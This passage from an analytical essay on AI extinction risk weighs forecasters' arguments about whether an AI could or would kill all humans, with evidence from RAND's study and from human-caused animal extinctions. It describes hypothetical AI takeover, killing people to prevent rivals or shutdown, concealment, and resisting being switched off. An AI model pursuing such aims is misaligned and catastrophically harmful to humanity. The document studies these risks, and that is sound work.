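The gap would also need to be bigger than Yudkowsky's figure suggests, because he treats the Sun as a point when it is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth. A gap at Mercury's distance would have to take up about 1/70,000 of the swarm to let light from the Sun's whole face reach us. Most of the light that came through would miss Earth, although collectors further out could catch it. Without those collectors, Arnault's bill would be about $2.4 million instead of $77, which he could still easily afford but would still need a reason to pay.

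## Would an AI need to kill people, and how hard would it be?

An AI could take over every mine, farm and power station on Earth without going after every person. Many of the sceptical forecasters thought that even an AI with a reason to kill billions of people would stop before killing everyone, because the last survivors would be hard to find and not worth looking for.

### Remote populations

One XPT team called the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so an AI could leave alive no more than one person in 1.6 million. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to indigenous groups without contact with the outside world. If either population survived, the outcome would not count as extinction.

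The usual reasons an AI might have for killing people hardly apply to people in remote places. They couldn't switch an AI off or build a rival to it, and they own little that it would want. One team thought that even an AI bent on turning everything into paper clips would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village.

In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic called Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 people in the Canadian Arctic that has no road to the rest of the country. Another sceptic, Ike, pointed out that about three-quarters of the people in Papua New Guinea live in the countryside at subsistence level, so if only they survived, more than seven million people would be left. Ike's example is better, because Iqaluit depends on ships and aircraft for food and fuel and might not last long without them.

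Wesley, from the concerned group, noticed that an event that left survivors in Papua New Guinea might still count as an existential catastrophe under the 2023 study's definition, since they would produce far less than $1 trillion a year. Blake answered that they would have to stay that poor for a million years to qualify. The study's other threshold, a population below 1 million, would also be hard to stay under. An event that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000, and if their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would pass a million in just over 22 years. But they might never recover if an AI ruled the planet and stopped them.

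Pascal agreed that killing everyone would be extremely hard with current technology, but he expected remote places to become easier to reach. He argued that an AI might win enough public support to oversee years of very fast development, after which few people would live out of reach and the AI would know where to find them. Ume, also from the concerned group, argued that a superintelligence would think of methods that people can't. Gus replied to such arguments that computing power might help less with carrying out an idea than with having it. Neither Ume nor Gus could offer much evidence, because nobody has observed a superintelligence.

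### Kim's dilemma

People in remote places pose no threat to an AI. Kim argued that everyone else would pose little threat to a very strong AI, and that a weaker AI would have more reason to attack but would be more likely to fail.

This makes extermination less likely, but how much less depends on what happens between the two extremes. Suppose an AI's need to attack falls exactly as fast as its ability rises. A weak AI might have a 90% chance of needing to attack and a 10% chance of succeeding, which makes a successful attack 9% likely. For a very strong AI the two figures are reversed, so the chance is still 9%. For an AI halfway between them, both figures are 50% and the chance is 25%. If the need lasted longer, so that an AI with an 80% chance of success still had an 80% chance of needing to attack, the chance of a successful attack would be 64%. These numbers are invented, but they show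 that Kim's argument is weakest for an AI that is already strong and still has something to fear.

Vincent, from the concerned group, expected early AIs to be in that position. They might be able to kill most people but still see humanity as a threat, so they would want to destroy the centres of human power and make sure nobody could retaliate.

An AI would probably be safe from being switched off once it had copies running where people couldn't reach them. The danger of people building a rival would last longer. An FRI moderator pointed out to Blake that an ambitious AI might lose a lot to a rival, since the whole universe is worth much more to it than half. So even an AI that no army could defeat might want to act quickly.

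But an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to prevent a rival. People can't build a superintelligence without data centres and advanced chips, so an AI could seize or destroy those, or watch the people who knew how to use them. That might involve killing a great many people, but it gives an AI no reason to attack subsistence farmers. Vincent thought that what happened next would depend on the system's whims, and that it might accommodate people for a while and then discard them or stop providing for them. Kim's dilemma is therefore a better argument against extermination than against mass killing.

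Nobody knows how long the dangerous period would last. If AI went from weak to overwhelmingly strong within weeks, people would have little time to resist. If the change took decades, many AIs would pass through the dangerous stage, but people would also have other AIs of similar strength to defend them, as Ike expected. Today's AIs are still at the weak end. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown, among other things.

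### A thousandth of an AI's resources

If killing everyone took almost no effort, an AI might do it for a very slight reason. Rosenberg and colleagues' report includes an exchange about this between Flint, Claire and Pascal.

Flint had assumed that exterminating humanity would take a long and determined effort. Pascal asked whether Flint would think differently if an AI could do it with less than 0.1% of its resources. Pascal would also think differently about extinction if causing it would always be difficult for any AI.

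Flint agreed the same day that if extermination were that easy, it would be a reason to change views, and thought a crux of their disagreement was how the benefits compared with the drawbacks. Returning to the comparison with ants, Claire thought that eliminating them all would take a lot of resources, but that if it took less than 0.1% of what humans have, "maybe we do take them out", leaving aside any objections from environmentalists.

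Pascal then observed that the share depends on how hard the task is and how much the AI controls. Other forecasters had already studied the difficulty, and Pascal broadly agreed with them, so the remaining question was how much power AI would eventually have. Pascal suggested two scenarios for economic growth. Over 30 years, output would increase by a factor of about 66 (1.15³⁰) if it grew by 15% a year, and about 2,600 (1.3³⁰) if it grew by 30% a year.

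| | 15% growth for 30 years | 30% growth for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| World output compared with today's | 66 times | 2,600 times |
| 0.1% of that output, compared with all of today's | 6.6% | 260% |
| Could AI cause extinction with under 0.1% of its resources? | Pascal: unlikely, without radical new technology | Pascal: fairly likely |

In the slower scenario, 0.1% of world output would be more than twice what governments now spend on their armed forces, and Pascal still thought it would probably be too little. In the faster one, it would be more than the world now produces in two years. Pascal thought that technology might also make extinction this easy, if it let AI use unlimited energy or rearrange molecules precisely.

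The middle row assumes that AIs control the whole economy. If they controlled a tenth of it, 0.1% of their resources would be a tenth as large. Slower growth would only postpone the result, because an economy growing at 15% a year would be 2,600 times its present size after 56 years.

The sceptics doubted that growth would be anywhere near this fast. Their median forecast was a 2% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070, compared with 43% for the concerned group. So the two sides could agree on the 0.1% test and still disagree about whether an AI would pass it this century.

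Even if killing people took few resources, the AI would also have to gain something by it. For an AI whose resources grew by 30% a year, using up 0.1% of them once to kill people would set it back by about a day and a half. If protecting people would delay it by the month that Christiano and Greenblatt guessed, an AI that cared nothing for people would lose less by killing them than by protecting them, but it would lose even less by doing neither. For example, it could ignore a remote village until it wanted the land or until its industry made the place uninhabitable.

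### How much of the disagreement is about the last survivors

Pascal noticed that the sceptics thought AI was about ten times as likely to kill 60% of humanity as to kill nearly everyone, while the concerned group thought it was only slightly more likely. Pascal asked whether the sceptics doubted an AI's intentions or its abilities.

Ash and Gus said their forecasts were mainly about ability. Blake thought ability and motive both mattered, and said people might use AI to kill a large part of humanity in a war but would be less likely to want everyone dead. Hank pointed out that civilisation could collapse without any malevolent AI, for example if someone used AI to modify a major crop and the crop failed.

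The study's question about the death of 60% of humanity covered disasters of this kind, because the only test of AI's role was whether the catastrophe would have happened without AI developed after 2022. Blake expected AI to be so widespread that it would probably play a major part in almost any disaster other than an asteroid strike. Some of the sceptics' 1% therefore reflects what people might do with AI rather than what an AI might want.

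| Median forecast for 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned group | Ratio between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Second row divided by the first | 12% | 63% | 5 |

The last row gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thought a disaster that killed most people would be to end humanity or civilisation. The groups differ by a factor of 5 on this probability, and by a factor of 32 on the probability that such a disaster would happen at all.

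If the concerned group had accepted the sceptics' 12%, its forecast of existential catastrophe would have fallen from 20% to about 4%, which is still more than 30 times the sceptics' forecast. If the sceptics had accepted the concerned group's 63%, their forecast would have risen only to about 0.6%. The two groups therefore disagree partly about remote survivors, but mostly about whether AI will kill people on such a scale.

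This calculation is rough, because the medians for the two questions may come from different people and an extinction that took fifty years might never kill 60% of people within five. The sceptics also disagreed about how likely such a disaster was to kill nearly everyone. Dean gave 2.1% for the death of 60% of people and 1.5% for the death of nearly everyone, which implies that most such disasters would kill almost everybody. Hank thought the smaller death toll was four or five times as likely as extinction.

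Riley explained that the concerned group's two forecasts were so close because an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of people would probably not care about the other 40%, and would have several reasons to kill them too.

### What RAND found

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the difficulty of extinction in a 2025 report called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

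Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. The three then tried to disprove it by looking at how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

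They concluded that a nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild the population. People would also survive an acceleration of ordinary climate change, even if they had to move to the poles. The team could not rule out extinction through a pandemic, although an AI would have to reach communities that isolated themselves. It also could not rule out extinction through deliberate warming far more severe than carbon dioxide emissions would cause.

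Vermeer writes that each of these scenarios would be immensely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction and gain control of the physical systems involved. It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide its actions long enough to succeed. It would also have to keep operating after society collapsed, to kill the remaining survivors. The team thought that an AI lacking any of these capabilities would fail, but that somebody could plausibly create one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) sums up the conclusion by saying that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

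An AI that killed everyone would have to keep operating without people, which supports Kim's argument about weaker AIs. If it still relied on human workers for electricity and spare parts, killing them would destroy it too. That protection would disappear if robots could do the same work.

The study is good evidence that extinction would be hard to cause with the threats it examined. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might invent something nobody has thought of, as one XPT team argued. The finding that extinction couldn't happen by accident is also limited to those scenarios. An AI whose industry overheated the planet could cause extinction without aiming to.

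An AI needs secrecy only while people can still stop it. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that people who lost control would probably never regain it, so an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan. If so, the difficulty of killing everyone protects people much less after a takeover than before one. But the AI would also have less to fear from people by then, as Kim said, and an extinction that took centuries would not affect a forecast for 2100.

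### Why distance protects people less from a changed climate

Remote communities protect humanity from an attacker because the attacker has to find each one. Suppose there are 100 isolated communities, each with an independent 5% chance of escaping. The chance that none escapes is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The attacker also gains less from each successive search, because it finds fewer people.

A change in the climate or the atmosphere affects all communities without anyone having to find them. If there is a 10% chance that the change is too severe for people to survive anywhere, there is at least a 10% chance that everyone dies, whether there are 100 communities or 10,000. Having more communities helps only if conditions differ enough from place to place. People near the poles might survive warming that killed everyone in the tropics, but a loss of oxygen would affect both, because winds mix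 the air worldwide.

Ash argued that an environmental change would have to be extremely fast to kill everyone, because people could adapt by moving or by building shelters with their own supplies of air and food. But building such shelters requires industry, and the subsistence farmers who would be safest from an attack have very little. The people best equipped to build them live in the rich, technically advanced countries that an AI would have most reason to attack. If an AI destroyed those countries' industry to protect itself, and later made the planet uninhabitable for other reasons, it could kill the farmers too without looking for them.

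## What human treatment of chimpanzees and other animals shows

Nobody has seen how a superintelligence would treat people, so both sides appeal to the long record of how people treat animals. Those who fear AI point out that humans rule the other species because humans are more intelligent, and the sceptics point out that humans have left most of those species alive.

### Two arguments from one comparison

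The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the first argument its usual name, the "gorilla problem", in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are far stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on what humans decide. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. His question is about power, so it would arise even if humans treated every gorilla well.

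One question in the 2023 study used the same comparison. Rosenberg and colleagues counted AI as having displaced humans only if it had as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The groups' median dates on this question were 2045 and 2450. Teshi, from the concerned group, expected an AI's aims to determine what happened to the planet, much as humans have shaped its surface more than other mammals have.

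Greater intelligence may not be enough to gain control over other species, however. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Humans owe their position largely to language and to knowledge built up over thousands of generations. This offers only limited reassurance about AI, because developers train AI systems on the written record of that knowledge.

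The sceptics made a different argument, mostly using different animals. Claire wrote, "We let the ants be, for the most part." Blake said the same of cockroaches, most of which live nowhere near people. One XPT team didn't expect an AI to exterminate raccoons, since they pose almost no threat to it, and thought the same of people living tribal lives in remote places. Another team thought that AIs might see people as ants, a nuisance but easily dealt with, and that any AIs that did get involved in human affairs would sooner control people than destroy them.

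Both arguments could be right. An AI might control humanity's fate, as humans control the gorillas', and never kill the last person. But ants, cockroaches and raccoons make humanity's chances look better than they are, because they are small and breed fast, and some of them do well on what people throw away. Humans are large, have few children and need a lot of land and food, which makes them more like the other great apes.

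### Chimpanzees and gorillas today

A few hundred thousand chimpanzees live in the wild, so there are more than 15,000 people for each one. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the standard list of threatened species, classes every great ape except humans as endangered or critically endangered.

Kühl and colleagues (2017), in *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%*, compared counts of chimpanzee nests from different years at 20 sites in West Africa. They estimated that the western subspecies lost 80% of its population and a fifth of its range between 1990 and 2014. The causes they list include hunting, farming, mining, new roads, disease, civil conflict and weak law enforcement, all of which can reduce chimpanzee numbers even if nobody wants the animals gone.

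Further east, *Guns, germs, and trees* (Strindberg and colleagues, 2018) estimated that there were about 360,000 western lowland gorillas, more than anyone had thought, but that their number was falling by 2.7% a year. The apes did best where guards kept poachers away, the forest was intact and there had been no Ebola.

Western chimpanzees have declined by an average of about 6.5% a year. If the human population fell that fast, it would shrink by 29% in five years. Deaths on that scale would be nearly three times the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe, but more than five billion people would still be alive. After 24 years, 1.6 billion would remain. The evidence from great apes therefore supports the concerned group's view on nearly everything except extinction, where it supports the sceptics' view, at least so far.

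### The animals that died out

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group reasoned from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The group's main example was the large mammals that disappeared from most continents as humans spread.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects historical rates that might serve as a starting point for forecasts about AI. It cites the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky's estimate that half of all species of large animals died out between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. Counted by genus, the next level up in biological classification, the loss was 67%.

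Scientists have argued for two centuries about how much humans contributed to the extinctions, since the climate was also changing. Svenning and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence and found little support for a major climate effect and strong support for human pressure. They stress that the extinctions hit large animals far harder than small ones, unlike any other extinction event in the past 66 million years. One would expect this pattern from hunting, because large animals provide the most meat and replace their losses slowly. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) disagree about North America. They used radiocarbon dates to track the numbers of people and large animals over time, and found that the animals declined as temperatures fell, with no consistent link to human population growth.

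Island extinctions are clearer cases. When Polynesian settlers arrived in New Zealand around 1300, it had nine species of moa, flightless birds of which the largest weighed over 200 kilograms. Moa had survived every ice age, but the settlers hunted them to extinction for food within about two centuries. Holdaway and colleagues (2014) concluded that the settlers were among the most thinly spread human populations on record. The passenger pigeon shows that large numbers don't reliably protect a species either. North America had billions of these birds in the early nineteenth century, perhaps half as many as there are people today. By 1914, hunters and loggers had wiped them out in pursuit of meat and timber, without any hostility towards the birds.

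The closest comparison is with other human species, which Wesley raised in the argument with Eve about paper clips. When *Homo sapiens* began to spread out of Africa in large numbers, Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans lived further east, and small-bodied human species probably lived on some islands of South-East Asia. All are now extinct. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans' spread through Europe.

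Even here, it is uncertain whether modern humans were the cause. Vaesen and colleagues (2019) modelled Neanderthal populations and found them small enough for inbreeding and bad luck to have ended them without any competition from modern humans. *Homo erectus* seems to have died out on Java more than 100,000 years ago, probably before modern humans arrived. The Neanderthals did not vanish completely, because they had children with modern humans, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from them. This is perhaps the nearest precedent for the gradual merger of humans and AI that some of the sceptics expected, though few people would be content for humanity to survive only as such a small part of what came next.

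One member of the concerned group lowered their forecast of an AI existential catastrophe from 22.9% to 17.5% because they found evidence of this kind "substantially less bleak" than expected. The new forecast was still almost 150 times the sceptics' median. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the evidence in one place as about other human species and in another as about non-human species. They removed the link to it for confidentiality, so nobody else can check how good it was.

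### Judging by the survivors

Someone who looks around for examples of how humans treat weaker species will find only species that humans haven't wiped out. They will see raccoons, which coexist with humans, but not moa, which humans hunted to extinction.

The distortion can be large. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, Svenning and colleagues count 11 that have survived to the present, or 19%. A person who knew only of the living elephants, rhinoceroses and hippopotamuses would see a survival rate of 100% after thousands of years of human dominance, and might conclude that giant herbivores are safe with us.

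Looking only at extinct species is just as misleading in the other direction. *How many species of mammals are there?* (Burgin et al., 2018) lists 6,495 species, of which 96, or about 1.5%, died out in recent centuries, while humans took over most of the planet's good land. But most mammals are rodents and bats, so the low figure is weak evidence about the fate of a large animal that needs the same land as the dominant species.

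It is hard to say which group humans would belong to. An average adult weighs about 60 kilograms, which is above the usual threshold for a large animal, and women rarely have more than one baby at a time. But humans also live on every continent, eat almost anything and, unlike moa, can understand what is happening to them. A fair sample would have to include every species humans ever met and give more weight to those that resembled us in the ways that mattered, but nobody knows which ways those are.

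### Extermination on purpose

Ike made a stronger claim than the other sceptics. Asked why an AI able to kill 60% of people would stop there, Ike replied that such a powerful AI would not see people as a significant threat. Ike also wrote of deliberate elimination, "We have not intentionally done that with any species."

This is wrong if viruses count. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization set out to eradicate the virus and declared success in 1980. In 2011 governments declared that rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle, had been eradicated too. Both viruses survive only in laboratories. Guinea worm, a parasite that grows up to a metre long inside people, is an animal, and health workers are trying to make it extinct. They have reduced human cases from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024.

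The smallpox campaign is also relevant to Claire's remark that humans might get rid of ants if it took less than a thousandth of their resources. The campaign cost about $300 million over 13 years, less than a thousandth of one per cent of world output in that time.

Ike is closer to the truth about larger animals, though people have tried to exterminate some of them. From 1888 to 1909 the government of Tasmania paid a pound for each dead adult thylacine, a striped marsupial the size of a large dog that farmers blamed for killing sheep. It paid more than 2,000 bounties. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. Disease and the loss of habitat probably contributed, and the government wanted to protect sheep, not eliminate a species. But thylacines by then lived only in Tasmania, so eliminating them there meant extinction. Similar campaigns eliminated wolves from Britain and most of the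 United States, and the species survived only because it also lived elsewhere.

In 1958 the Chinese government told its citizens to exterminate sparrows because they ate grain, but the sparrows also ate insects. In *Campaigning for Extinction*, Frank and colleagues (2025) compared counties where the land suited sparrows with counties where it didn't. They estimated that killing the birds caused nearly a fifth of the crop losses in the famine that followed, and almost two million deaths.

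Humans do exterminate species on purpose, but mainly when a species does them serious harm. Ike partly acknowledged this by adding that no species is a threat to our existence. Whether an AI treated people like raccoons or like smallpox would depend on how much they could harm it and whether it had an easier way to prevent that harm. As Ike pointed out earlier in the discussion, humans have also caused far more extinctions by accident than on purpose. Even if an AI had no reason to exterminate people, it could still wipe them out unintentionally, as humans did the moa.

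### Why humans spare some animals

People have several reasons for leaving animals alive, and an AI would share some of them more than others.

One reason people keep other animals alive is that they are useful. Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) estimated that the world's livestock and other domesticated mammals weigh about 630 million tonnes, compared with 20 million for all wild land mammals. Being useful is often unpleasant for the animals, though, since people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. People also keep far fewer animals once they no longer need them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. An AI might similarly keep people for their labour until it had robots that worked better.

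Another reason is that humans depend on ecosystems, as the sparrow campaign showed. Blake thought this would apply to an AI too, because life on Earth evolved to be so deeply interconnected that even cockroaches are useful, and an AI would become part of the same ecosystem. This seems doubtful. People who damage the living world eventually go hungry, because crops need soil, rain and often insects, but a data centre needs electricity and cooling. An AI would at first depend on the human economy instead, and it could try to end that dependence.

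Some animals are alive because people failed to kill them. Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer, gives an example in his 2016 talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging wheat farms, but the birds scattered, and the army withdrew after killing a small fraction of them. Cegłowski also says that Stephen Hawking would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier. He argues from these examples that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee that you will get your way.

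The Emu War counts against the idea that a superintelligence could do anything it liked, but the army sent only two machine guns. When the government later paid hunters to kill emus, they claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. Separate kinds of emu on Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island had already died out in the nineteenth century, within decades of European settlers arriving, without any organised campaign against them. Humans have also become much better at eradicating animals deliberately. Spatz and colleagues (2022) found that 88% of 1,550 attempts to remove invasive animals such as rats and goats from islands had succeeded.

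The last reason is care, and spending on conservation is a rough measure of it. *Financing Nature* (Deutz and colleagues, 2020) put worldwide spending on protecting biodiversity at between $124 billion and $143 billion in 2019, or about 0.15% of world output. Some of that money protects water supplies and farmland that people need, so the total overstates how much people care about other species for their own sake. In the same year, governments spent two to four times as much on subsidies that harm biodiversity.

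Even so, 0.15% is more than a million times the share of its resources that Christiano thinks an AI would have to give up to keep people alive, and the western chimpanzee was still declining. A small share of the world's income can save a species if people spend it in the right place. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016, thanks to armed guards, vets and tourists who pay large sums to see them. Elsewhere, the people who decide what happens to a forest often need it for farmland or meat, and those who care about its chimpanzees live thousands of miles away.

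An AI that could already expand into space might want Earth much less than poor farmers want the apes' land, but one still building its industry on Earth would be in much the same position as the farmers.

When people do think hard about eliminating a harmful species, they tend to hesitate. Kaebnick and colleagues (2025), a group of ethicists and biologists, asked whether it would be right to use genetic engineering to make species such as the New World screwworm extinct. The screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat livestock, and occasionally people, alive. They concluded that deliberate extinction could be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. If an AI were as cautious about eliminating humanity, people would probably survive. But Stone Age hunters were about as intelligent as the people who now run nature reserves, and nobody has shown that intelligence by itself produces such scruples.

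### Trading with ants

Animals also do badly out of humans because they can't negotiate. People who expect a superintelligence to ignore human offers sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, replies in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that the obstacle is communication, since ants have plenty to offer. They could clean the insides of pipes, mend cracks in places nobody can reach, chase pests off crops, or agree to stay out of kitchens, all in return for tiny amounts of food. People would value these services and couldn't get most of them by force. Nobody can explain such a deal to an ant, but people and AI systems can already talk to each other.

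Humans trade with at least one wild animal, and a simple signal is enough to make this work even though the two species are very unequal. In northern Mozambique, the greater honeyguide, a bird, leads people to bees' nests. The people smoke out the bees and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016) played recordings while walking through the bush, and found that the chance of finding a nest with a bird's help was 54% with the honey-hunters' traditional call, compared with 17% with other sounds.

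The same case shows the weakness of Grace's argument. In parts of Africa where people now buy sugar or keep bees in hives, they have stopped following honeyguides, and the birds have largely stopped calling to them. Being able to talk makes trade possible, but trade continues only while the stronger side has no better way to get what it wants. Honeyguides can go back to living without people, but humans could go back to living without an AI only if it left them somewhere to live.

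### Differences between people and gorillas

Some researchers think people who make this comparison confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people associate the two because humans evolved as social and often violent primates, and intelligence helped individuals gain rank and leave more offspring. Intelligence alone, they write, doesn't create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". An AI has no such ancestry, so it would want to dominate only if somebody built it to.

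The sceptics are probably right that a wish for status is an accident of our evolution. But the moa, the passenger pigeon and the western chimpanzee suffered mostly because people wanted food, timber and farmland, and a drive to dominate had little to do with it. Freitas-Groff mentions even starker cases from the distant past, involving organisms with no ambitions at all. Cyanobacteria, microbes that give off oxygen, may have triggered a worldwide ice age, and the first burrowing worms may have helped to wipe out many of the earliest animals. When Russell debated LeCun and others online in 2019, he pointed out that a robot sent to fetch coffee would need no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off.

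LeCun also expected engineers to build in safeguards, which points to the most important difference in humanity's favour. People choose how to train AI systems, can study them before releasing them, and can change or delete the ones they dislike. The gorillas' ancestors didn't design or test humans, had no say in what humans would want, and had no idea that anything was happening. Blake, discussing the same debate on a call with Wesley, wasn't sure that today's safeguards were sufficient or that people would invent better ones in time, and guessed that the effort would be "haphazard and partially effective".

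A domesticated animal might therefore be a better model for AI than a rival species. Over thousands of years, people turned wolves into dogs, most of which like people. But breeders have always been cleverer than their dogs and could get rid of any that bit. It is unclear whether people could keep that kind of control over a superintelligent AI, which would be cleverer than they are.

People could build a rival superintelligence, whereas gorillas could never create a second human species to compete with the first. This gives an AI a strong reason to restrain or kill people that humans never had with gorillas. People can also hack power stations and fire missiles, which gorillas can't. These abilities give people a better chance of defending themselves, but they also give an AI more reason to attack.

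The speed of change matters too. Africa south of the Sahara lost fewer of its large mammals than any other inhabited continent. A common explanation is that these animals evolved alongside humans and their ancestors for two million years or more, and learned to be wary while the hunters were still bad at hunting. The moa first met skilled hunters around 1300 and had no chance to adapt. If AI overtakes people slowly, as the sceptics expected, people and their institutions may have time to adjust. If it happens within a few years, as many in the concerned group expected, humanity will be more like the moa, with little chance to adapt.

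### Can the comparison supply a base rate?

Good forecasters usually begin with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff tried to find one for AI, and his best candidate was the share of existing species that died out because a new intelligent species arrived.

| Comparison | Rate of extinction |
|---|---|
| Large-animal species lost after humans arrived | 50% |
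| The same, averaged over the 8 living species of great ape | 6.25% |
| The same, averaged over about 450 species of primate | 0.11% |
| Mammal species that may die out within 100 years, on current trends | 16% |
| Extra risk to a bird species for each mammal predator that people introduce | 0.6% |
| Extra risk to a bird species for each mammal herbivore that people introduce | 0% |

In the second and third rows, Freitas-Groff takes into account other intelligent animals, such as chimpanzees and orangutans, whose arrival didn't wipe out anything as far as he knows. If the newcomer is classed as "a great ape", only one in eight has been a disaster for its neighbours, so he divides the 50% by eight. If it is classed as "a primate", he divides by 450.

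The answer therefore depends almost entirely on what AI is like. Treating it as one more clever primate gives an estimate of 0.11%, which happens to be almost the same as the sceptics' median forecast of 0.12%. The estimate rises to 50%, well above the concerned group's 20%, if AI's position relative to us is assumed to be like ours relative to other animals. The data can't settle which view is right, and the second rests on a single case. No other species has ever had humanity's advantage over the rest, so we can't tell whether the losses that followed were typical.

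Freitas-Groff's weighted average of such figures, for the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, is 6.7%. He adjusted for the likelihood that an AI would act much faster than early humans did. Another averaging method, which gives the highest figures less influence, produces 0.5%. He describes the exercise as rough. The estimates might be too high because people get to design AI, but he leans slightly towards thinking them too low, because an AI might be far more intelligent in absolute terms than any animal has been, and might keep improving itself.

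Another problem is treating a share of species as a probability. If half of all large species died out, that doesn't mean each had a 50% chance of extinction. Slow-breeding animals on islands were nearly certain to die out, while most African antelopes were fairly safe. Anyone applying the rate to humans would have to assume that we were picked at random from those species.

When Freitas-Groff combined animals with other comparisons, including past inventions and the power of governments and companies, his averages ranged from 0.03% to 4% for the probability of human extinction by 2070, and from 16% to 26% for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control. Both ranges involve a lot of personal judgement, but the gap between them fits what has happened to great apes such as chimpanzees, which have lost a lot of forest to people over the past century but have not gone extinct.

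The animal record is therefore better evidence about power than about extinction. It shows that a more capable species can ruin a weaker one without hating or even noticing it, which answers the sceptics who thought extinction would take a special motive. It also shows that domination can last a very long time without ending in extinction, which counts against the view that one must quickly lead to the other. It is too loose a base rate to favour a forecast of 0.12% over one of 20%, or the reverse. A forecaster could reasonably use it to rule out a figure as low as one in a million for extinction once a superintelligence exists, but the sceptics' low forecasts for 2100 also depend on their doubts that one will exist by then and on how many other things they think would have to go wrong.

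## Is the extinction story too specific to believe?

Rosenberg and colleagues report that, at the end of the 2023 study, three of the eleven sceptics said they disagreed with the concerned group mainly because they thought too many things would have to go wrong before AI killed everyone.

People who call the extinction story too specific can mean three things. A detailed story can seem more likely than it is, an argument with many steps can fail at any of them, and people who reason about the future without observations have often been wrong. Answering one of these objections can leave the other two unanswered.

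### Why detail makes a story convincing

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging that two things are more likely to both be true than one of them is. They told students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first description can't be more likely than the second.

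Professional forecasters make the same mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The first group's average answer was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. Adding the invasion could only make the scenario less probable, but it gave a reason for suspending relations, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

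Stories about AI extinction can have the same effect. The claim that an AI will kill everyone by bribing a laboratory technician to make a virus is easier to picture than the claim that an AI will kill everyone by some means, but it is less probable. People who have read many such stories may well overestimate the danger.

The same suspicion applies to the sceptics' own expectations, since James's immune system of AIs hunting other AIs is also a vivid story. The fallacy concerns only how detail affects people's judgement, not how likely the claim is without the detail.

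### Multiplying six steps

A conjunctive argument depends on several claims all being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is the product of their individual probabilities, which falls quickly as claims are added.

| Chance of each step | Chance that all six happen | Chance that at least one doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 80% | 26% | 74% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |

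Small disagreements about each step also multiply into a large disagreement about the conclusion. If there are six steps, giving each a probability of a little under a third yields 0.12%, the sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe. Giving each a little over three-quarters yields 20%, the concerned group's median. Two people could therefore differ by a factor of less than two and a half at every step and reach forecasts that differ by a factor of 167.

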